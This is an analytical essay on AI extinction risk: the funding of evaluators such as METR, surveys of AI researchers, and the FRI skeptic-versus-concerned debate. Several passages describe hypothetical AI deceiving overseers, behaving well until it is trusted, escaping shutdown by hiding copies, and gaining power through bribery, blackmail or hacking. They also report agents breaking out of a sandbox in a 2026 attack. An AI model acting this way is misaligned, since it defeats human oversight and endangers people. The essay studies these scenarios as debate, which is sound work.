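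The second step is the weakest. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier labs, though it does use a lot of free access to their models. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, but not Coefficient or Good Ventures. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through a collaborative fund connected with TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Some of Moskovitz's money may reach METR through pooled funds, but that is very different from having METR on his payroll.

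Even if it did, the incentive would be weak, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a harsh METR report cut the value of the foundation's $7.7 billion stake by 1 percent, or $77 million. If the foundation gave away 5 percent of its assets each year and 2 percent of that eventually reached METR, METR would lose $77,000 a year, too little to justify risking its reputation.

Tallinn gives the critics a stronger case. METR lists recommendations by his Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* looks mainly at his role as the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' safety practices. It also reports that he led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and sits on the company's board as an observer. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods, and SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI's three downgrades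 suggest that its ratings aren't simply friendly. But in medicine, an early investor in a drug company who funded the institute testing its drug would have to disclose this whatever the results.

METR's personal ties may matter more than its funding. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any power it has. None of these objections depends on Moskovitz owning shares.

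METR's findings don't fit Bass's account very well. A summary in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A critic could call that going easy on Anthropic, but it is a poor way to spread fear, and Bass's argument requires METR to do both.

Others have repeated the charge and added to it. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that Sacks questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from a group that campaigns against online censorship, complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. Her views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly.

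### How like industry money is it?

Philanthropists can practice industrial selection as easily as drug companies can. Someone who thinks extinction risk is nonsense would have little reason to apply to Tallinn's fund. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism in 2023 and two years later started a nonprofit, LawZero, with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. The money gave him more staff and a bigger platform for a concern he already held.

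One difference from the tobacco industry is that most of these grants are public. Weiss-Blatt could build her map because donors and recipients publish so much, whereas it took lawsuits to reveal who chose the industry's special projects. This openness also makes comparisons with company funding misleading. Public records missed most of the company money that went to the journal editors in Bak-Coleman's study, so an investigator who finds more ties to foundations than to companies may just have found the ties that were easier to look up. Some money on the safety side is not public, including anonymous donations to its political committees.

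The donors also mostly don't sell AI, though the Anthropic shares do matter here. If a foundation really held $7.7 billion of them, and a pause in AI development halved their value, it would lose $3.85 billion, nearly as much as Moskovitz and Tuna had given away by 2025. A foundation in that position acts against its financial interest when it funds people who campaign for a pause. Funding evaluators that Anthropic welcomes is much less of a sacrifice. The policies donors support are therefore better evidence of their motives than how much they talk about the danger, and Tallinn's support for restricting AI counts in his favor.

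This problem is likely to grow. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and Stan calls independent scrutiny a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". Anthropic's founders have promised to give away much of their wealth, although the pledges aren't legally binding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who works in the field, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn both depend heavily on AI companies' valuations and asks what would happen to safety funding in a crash. One commenter answers that it might not matter, because safety money would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

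The best-known people were mostly concerned about AI before the large fortunes arrived, though there was always some money. Alexander points to a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei had no job in technology then, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist. Moskovitz and Tuna made their first gift for AI risk, $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, about two years later. But the 2013 debate was about the strategy of Yudkowsky's nonprofit, which already depended on donations from people who had the same fears as Yudkowsky.

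The question is harder to answer for younger researchers. Someone who entered the field through a paid fellowship in 2022 started her career and developed much of her worry at the same time, and there is no earlier record of her views to check.

Grantees sometimes publish results that make AI look less impressive or less dangerous. In a randomized trial, METR found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result it cites to potential donors in *Why donate?*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient according to The Stanford Review, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. The superforecasters in the tournament, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at well under 1 percent.

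Coefficient kept funding the institute after a result that tobacco lawyers would have buried, which suggests that it wants to know the answer, at least on forecasting questions. But a funder can tolerate a low estimate more easily than an argument that its whole program is a waste of money, and it is much less clear that anyone could get a grant to make that argument. Nobody seems to have scored these grantees' conclusions against those of comparable researchers without such funding, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking.

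## How divided are AI researchers when they are surveyed?

Whether anyone is amplifying a view about AI extinction depends partly on how many AI researchers hold it. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

### The latest edition

Grace's team collected answers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

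AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent saw one of them. In the general version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version replaces the AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

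The mean answer to the general version was 18.3 percent, and the median was 10 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

The researchers agreed much less about what to do. Most (72 percent) wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But 34 percent would feel most optimistic if AI progress were faster, 34 percent if it were slower, and 29 percent if its pace stayed the same. More were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 percent) than about powerful AI with the wrong goals (46 percent).

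### Five percent or over half?

People who cite these surveys sometimes say that the median researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, and sometimes that over half put it at 10 percent or more. The two claims come from different questions or different years. They can't both describe the same set of answers, because if over half of the answers are 10 percent or higher, the median must be at least 10 percent.

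| Question | Year | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run impact "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2023 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 2023 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 2023 | 10% | 51% |
| The three extinction versions combined | 2024 | 10% | 51% |

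The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the combined median for 2024.

The median on the general version doubled between 2023 and 2024, which looks like a dramatic change but mostly isn't. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10 percent passes half. If we weight the three versions from 2023 by how many people answered each, that share was

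(0.47 × 1,321 + 0.51 × 661 + 0.41 × 655) ÷ 2,637 ≈ 0.465

A rise of about four and a half percentage points, to 51 percent, therefore doubled the median. The mean on the general version rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent.

The wording of the question matters too. Loss of control is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the question about loss of control should get lower estimates than the general question. In 2023 it got slightly higher ones. The gap is small enough to be chance, but naming a cause may also have made extinction easier to imagine.

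The question about long-run impact has a different format. Respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and then divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent on the general extinction question. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered the answers.

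Accurate figures from the same survey can make researchers sound either calm or frightened. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. But nearly half of that 68 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

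These figures all combine extinction with disempowerment, which AI Impacts included to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity. It concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

### Eight years of answers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first edition of the survey, in which researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad long-run outcome and 20 percent to an extremely good one. The median for an extremely good outcome had fallen to 10 percent by 2022, while the median for an extremely bad one was still 5 percent in 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers giving at least 10 percent to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, although the 2023 survey came a few months after the extinction statement.

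Researchers were already worried in 2016, when there was much less money in AI, and the wave of warnings in 2023 didn't noticeably increase their worry. This is some evidence against the idea that a publicity campaign frightened them. Support for more safety research grew from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, but has risen only slightly since.

### Do company researchers answer differently?

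In 2023, the median estimate of extinction risk was the same for researchers in industry and academia. Press coverage of the 2024 edition doesn't break down the results by employer, so the 2023 comparison is still the most direct test available.

Alexander claims that experts outside AI companies are just as worried as those inside, citing the 2024 results, in which most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The results show that many academics are worried, but comparing them with company staff requires separate figures for each group. Grace's team also thinks frontier labs are underrepresented, since they publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. The industry respondents in these surveys therefore work mostly at other companies.

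For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, including academics and frontier lab staff, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the lab researchers that such automation would lead to explosive growth. This is the opposite of what we would expect if labs encouraged their staff to play down AI's potential. It fits the theory that labs encourage hype, but lab researchers may also have seen more capable systems, or have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

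### Other samples, other answers

A survey published in 2025 asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the person who hand-coded most of the answers describes the worries as "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests.

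This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. A person can think there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something that is happening already, just as most people who accept that they might die in a car crash would name a different main worry. But it does show that the extinction question draws out a concern that few researchers would raise first. (The larger survey also had a response rate of only 4 percent.)

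*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so the finding is less alarming relative to Grace's results than it sounds.

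The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not at all. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Concern may have grown since 2024, but a poll of 103 people with different questions can't establish that.

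### Who bothers to answer?

About nine in ten of the people Grace's team contacted for the 2024 edition didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would overstate the level of worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme example of such self-selection. Among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, the median answer to an adapted version of the general question was about 50 percent before the event began.

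In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked critics of the survey how large they thought the bias might be. He suggested, as an example, that concerned researchers might be three times as likely to respond. If that were true of the 2024 survey, and "concerned" meant giving at least a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone invited would be

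(0.51 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.51 ÷ 3 + 0.49) ≈ 0.26

So even a bias that strong would leave about a quarter of the field at 10 percent or more.

The real bias is probably smaller. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid people to take part. 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because it raised extinction. The strongest evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to be campaigners, and their median was also 5 percent.

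Some of those people, however, chose an option whose example was "I can't remember thinking about this". Their answers help to show that campaigners didn't produce the 5 percent figure, but they also show that some of the experts surveyed were guessing about a subject they had barely considered.

### Leading questions and small numbers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. AI Impacts answers that half of the 2023 respondents were asked about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and that differently worded questions got similar answers. But all of those questions mention extinction, so comparing them can't show the effect of mentioning it.

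Many people also find it hard to express very small probabilities. In a separate study, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. The same shift would turn an AI researcher's answer of 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

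Grace doubts that the effect is this large among AI researchers. A researcher who meant one in a million would more likely enter 0 or 1 percent than 5, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. These are good reasons to doubt an error that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Someone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it" could easily write 5 percent when 1 percent is closer to what she believes.

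### Guesses without a method

AI researchers have no established way to calculate the chance of extinction, and their other forecasts are inconsistent. In the 2024 edition of the survey, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance for 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 56 years apart.

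Trained forecasters have also given much lower numbers than subject experts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, mentioned earlier, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent. The experts knew more about AI, but neither group had a track record on questions like this one.

AI Impacts accepts that the answers are rough guesses. It argues that they still refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. It also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess, whether or not it is stated. These arguments do little to make the answers more reliable as estimates of the risk, but even if the experts are all wrong, a survey can still show whether they agree.

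### Who paid?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research for the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey. The acknowledgments include Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Alexander Berger, among many others. A critic who distrusts company-funded research should be equally wary of these surveys.

Grace replies that her team had little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The first point doesn't rule out industrial selection, because the money may have been easy to find because donors liked the questions she asks. The team has also published its questions and anonymized data, which is more reassuring because a skeptic could repeat the survey.

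A different team asked a similar question in 2022. Of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5 percent of the target group took part, and respondents could call a catastrophe plausible while giving it much less than a 10 percent chance. Still, this survey also found that a large minority, but not a majority, took the danger seriously.

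### Compared with climate change

Studies of climate scientists and their papers usually find that about 97 percent or more of those who take a position agree that humans are warming the planet. No result on AI extinction shows nearly that much agreement. In 2024, researchers split almost in half over whether the chance of extinction was at least 10 percent. In 2023, 42 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent.

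A company that promotes skeptics of AI extinction is therefore not contradicting a consensus, so an accusation that it manufactured doubt would have to be based on what it privately knew. Campaigners also cannot claim that most experts expect AI to kill everyone, since the median researcher puts the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent.

Giving a skeptic and a concerned guest equal airtime misrepresents expert opinion less on AI than on climate change. But if the skeptic puts the risk at zero and the other guest puts it at 80 percent, viewers won't hear from the many researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely, though far from negligible.

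The comparison with climate is also a little unfair to AI researchers. Climate scientists agree about the cause of a change they have already measured. If someone asked them for the chance that warming will end civilization, their answers would presumably vary a lot too.

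## Why do informed people disagree about systems that have not been built?

Surveys show that AI researchers are divided over extinction, but not why. Part of the answer is arithmetic. Most stories about losing control of AI have several steps, and two people who differ moderately about each step will differ enormously about the outcome. One way to divide the story is:

1. Someone builds AI that is far more capable than people.
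2. Its goals diverge from ours.
3. It escapes correction, so that nobody can retrain it or shut it down.
4. It gains enough power to override human decisions.
5. The outcome is permanent.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. If one person gives every step a probability of 0.8 and another gives every step 0.3, they get

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

The first person's estimate is 33 percent and the second's is 0.24 percent, about 135 times lower. Both could reach these estimates without a sponsor's influence or an unusual opinion about any single step.

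This kind of calculation can mislead. A skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, especially if they forget that some steps make others more likely. For instance, an AI is more likely to gain power if nobody can shut it down. The five steps also describe only one route to catastrophe. Adding, say, a 2 percent chance that people would use AI to make a weapon that kills nearly everyone would barely change the first person's estimate, but it would raise the second's about ninefold.

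### The arguments at each step

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for a slow first step. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to find uses for a new method, test it and rearrange their work around it, and they move slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Yoshua Bengio had already answered similar arguments in a 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He thinks that nobody can be confident human-level AI is far off, and that governments need the time to prepare even if it is.

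Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would require developers to recognize the danger in advance and all hold back. New abilities have often surprised the people who built the models, and no lab joined the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter.

The argument that an AI's goals will diverge from ours often starts with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. People are bad at saying exactly what they want, so an AI that pursues the goal they gave it may do something terrible. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, almost any goal also gives an AI reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals.

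Skeptics answer that this shows what could happen, but not that it is likely. Some of the clearest versions of their case come from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute debate, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Skeptics argued that an AI trained on human data would probably pick up human values, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to get things done. A concerned participant replied that an AI can learn to imitate human behavior without thinking like a human, and might then behave very differently in a new situation.

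On the third step, Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think a superintelligence would expect this and could hide copies of itself, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. That is a good reply if a superintelligence appears suddenly and already has wide access. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can avoid that situation by limiting what each system can reach, monitoring it, and trusting it with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. But an AI with bad goals would have a strong reason to behave well until people trusted it.

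Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which matters for the fourth step. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors similarly argue that an AI would depend on people for electricity and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. They say it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and hack into weapons systems. Concerned participants in the debate added that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail humans.

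The last step depends on what counts as permanent. Killing every human is very hard, and one skeptic pointed out that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every cockroach. But people have driven many large mammals to extinction, often without meaning to, and concerned participants expected an AI to similarly take the resources we live on. An AI could also take control permanently and leave most people alive, so the difficulty of killing everyone is a stronger argument against extinction than against permanent disempowerment.

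Some critics accept parts of this story but think the real problem is human recklessness, poor judgment and malice. They say that reducing these would leave little need for special research on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues object that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which human failings matter most. They add that if every AI disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce human failings is uninformative. They also note that Hinton and LeCun disagree so sharply that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that people will manage the risk well.

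### Eight weeks of argument

The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It had 22 participants and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The 11 skeptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organizers expected each concerned participant to put the chance above 10 percent.

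The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued in an online forum and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, where they had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics also read background material and questioned AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
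| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even after eight weeks, the most worried skeptic gave a lower probability of existential catastrophe than the least worried member of the other group. The term covered only human extinction or a collapse of the population or economy to a tiny fraction of today's for at least a million years. An AI that ruled over a large and prosperous human population wouldn't count. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the institute's summary, one reader said he thought extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction possibly misleading.

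Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Most participants in both groups were also satisfied with their opponents, though some still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

Small differences at each step compound into a large difference in the final medians. If the five steps were equally likely, the concerned group's 20 percent would mean about 72 percent per step, and the skeptics' 0.12 percent would mean about 26 percent. But the two groups nearly agreed on something close to the first step, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave this a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88 percent. So most of the disagreement must be about what happens after that,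 including how long such an AI would take to become far more capable than people at everything.

### Which questions explained the gap?

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that would change people's estimates, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of these questions would be settled by 2030, and no single one explained much of the disagreement.

The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, a "yes" would widen the gap to about 30.3 points and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. They jointly gave "yes" about a 22 percent chance, so the gap they should expect afterward was

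0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

Learning the answer would therefore remove only about 5 percent of their disagreement. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant worrying less if years passed without such a finding.

The skeptics had a logical reason to expect their estimates to change so little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because a one in ten chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. But evidence could still change their estimates. If METR found all three abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 percent.

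Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Faster American economic growth, a popular topic in debates about AI, wouldn't change either group's median estimate.

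The groups' answers were much closer when the organizers asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Skeptic median | Concerned median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
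| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up.) So many of the skeptics still saw AI as dangerous, but they expected the danger to arrive later and to be less likely to kill everyone. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the deepest disagreement may not be about AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail somewhere. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other species when humans arrived. One participant noticed that skeptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. If survival needed five things to go right,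 each with a probability of 0.8, humanity would have a 33 percent chance of surviving.

Temperament may play a part, as Hinton suspects. The skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. According to the summary, this hints that they were more conscientious. The evidence is very weak, because each group had 11 people and only one group was recruited from a forecasting tournament.

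### Doubt without a sponsor

Nine of the 11 skeptics were generalist forecasters, and nothing suggests that an AI company paid for their opinions. They also remained skeptical after about 80 hours of exposure to the opposing case. This is good evidence that informed people can sincerely think the risk is tiny.

The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week, though some put in extra unpaid time. Payment didn't depend on what they concluded. The money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds much of the work on AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy staff recommended or approved the domain experts on the concerned side and suggested some of the skeptics' reading, including essays by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. If the funding influenced the skeptics at all, it should have made them more worried.

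The concerned group's persistence is weaker evidence because many of its members came through the funder's network, so they may have had professional or social reasons to stay worried. Still, six of them lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

The organizers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it isn't surprising that they still disagreed at the end. Scientists in other fields often still disagree after adversarial collaborations too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scientists who had taken part in one said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

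*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed article on the debate in *Risk Analysis*, doesn't add a second group of participants, and nobody appears to have repeated the exercise with new ones. The debate also doesn't rule out industrial selection, since an AI company could still fund skeptics who are sincere.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

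In another essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates like these. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use tested theory to calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a tested theory, so they must rely on personal judgment. Nobody can check how good a forecaster is at predicting an event that can happen only once.

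The institute's results strongly support this objection. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days, which is little evidence of their skill at predicting 2100. People's answers could also change, even in direction. The organizers asked participants how likely existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any such disaster. Individual answers ranged from 6 percent to 90 percent.

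Small differences in the estimates for each step become large differences when the steps are multiplied. Raising the probability of each of the five steps from 0.3 to 0.4 roughly quadruples the result, from 0.24 percent to about 1 percent, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.3 from one of 0.4 on questions like these.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that a single probability is often the wrong way to express AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Imagine a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you haven't seen. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four might. Giving both numbers, rather than one in between, shows a decision-maker how much you don't know. An AI expert could similarly give a low figure for the risk the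 evidence establishes and a high one for the risk it can't rule out.

The objection applies to both sides, because the skeptics' 0.12 percent has no better foundation than the concerned group's 20 percent. In his 2024 essay, Bengio rejects the comparison between worrying about AI and Pascal's wager, in which a minuscule chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. He sees no good argument that the chance is minuscule. Several skeptics in the debate thought that even a small risk was too high. One said that policymakers should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as they would to a 25 percent chance.

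### Do views respond to evidence?

Some have already changed. Schmidt, whose skepticism Baum noted in 2018, was warning of an existential threat by 2023, though he was thinking mainly of malicious people using AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously. (Concerned participants had often predicted that specific new policies would hardly affect their estimates, so people may not know in advance what will move them.)

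Some predictions about AI's abilities can also now be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI models reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more, which should make people trust the skeptics' timelines less. But being good at math doesn't show that an AI will have dangerous goals or escape control.

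LeCun attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to obedient agents in a bad sandbox, while Coxon sees it as a warning of what smarter agents will do. Both explanations predict that agents will break out of a leaky sandbox, so the attack can't do much to settle which is right.

One of the 2023 cruxes comes close to describing what happened. It was whether, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it had shown "power-seeking behavior", with hacking on its own initiative listed as an example. Whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies is debatable, because stopping a test isn't the same as disabling a model and, if LeCun is right, the agents weren't acting on their own initiative.

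If it did qualify, the median concerned participant's estimate would be 30 percent, compared with about 18 percent if nothing of the kind happened by 2030. The median skeptic's estimates would be 0.20 and 0.12 percent. The event would therefore multiply the odds by about 2 for the concerned group and about 1.7 for the skeptics. These are rough comparisons of medians, but they suggest that both groups would treat the event as evidence of similar strength. The gap between them would still widen in percentage points because their starting estimates were so different.

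LeCun's explanation will look worse if agents keep breaking out of sandboxes that independent engineers consider well built, and Coxon's will look worse if much more capable agents stay contained for years.

Gary Marcus agrees with parts of both sides. He has long argued that today's language models are unreliable and a poor route to human-level intelligence, but he took Coxon's warning seriously even though he disputed its timing. He can doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence by 2030 and still want governments to prepare for one. An AI that reasoned and planned reliably would remove much of his doubt about timing, but he would still want someone to explain how it could kill everyone.

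## Do experts' stated views follow their interests?

If AI researchers' views on extinction follow their interests, their views should change when their interests do. Several of the best-known people in the debate have changed jobs, founded companies or risked a fortune since 2013, and most of them made statements with known dates both before and after.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google from 2013 to 2023. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. In March 2023 CBS asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity. He answered that it was "not inconceivable" and declined to say more. By early May he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut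 behind it*. Alexander quotes him putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent.

Geoffrey Hinton's job at Google seems to have affected how much he said more than what he believed. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control smarter machines. The big change was in his estimate of when general-purpose AI would arrive, and he made that public while still at Google, telling CBS it might be 20 years away or less. He was also 75 and famous, so he had less to lose by leaving than most researchers would.

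Yoshua Bengio has been a professor in Montreal throughout and has never worked at a frontier lab. In a 2016 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he played down the danger and said some people grossly overestimated how far AI had come. In 2023 he began campaigning about the risk. No employer rewarded him for this, and his nonprofit received nearly $30 million two years later.

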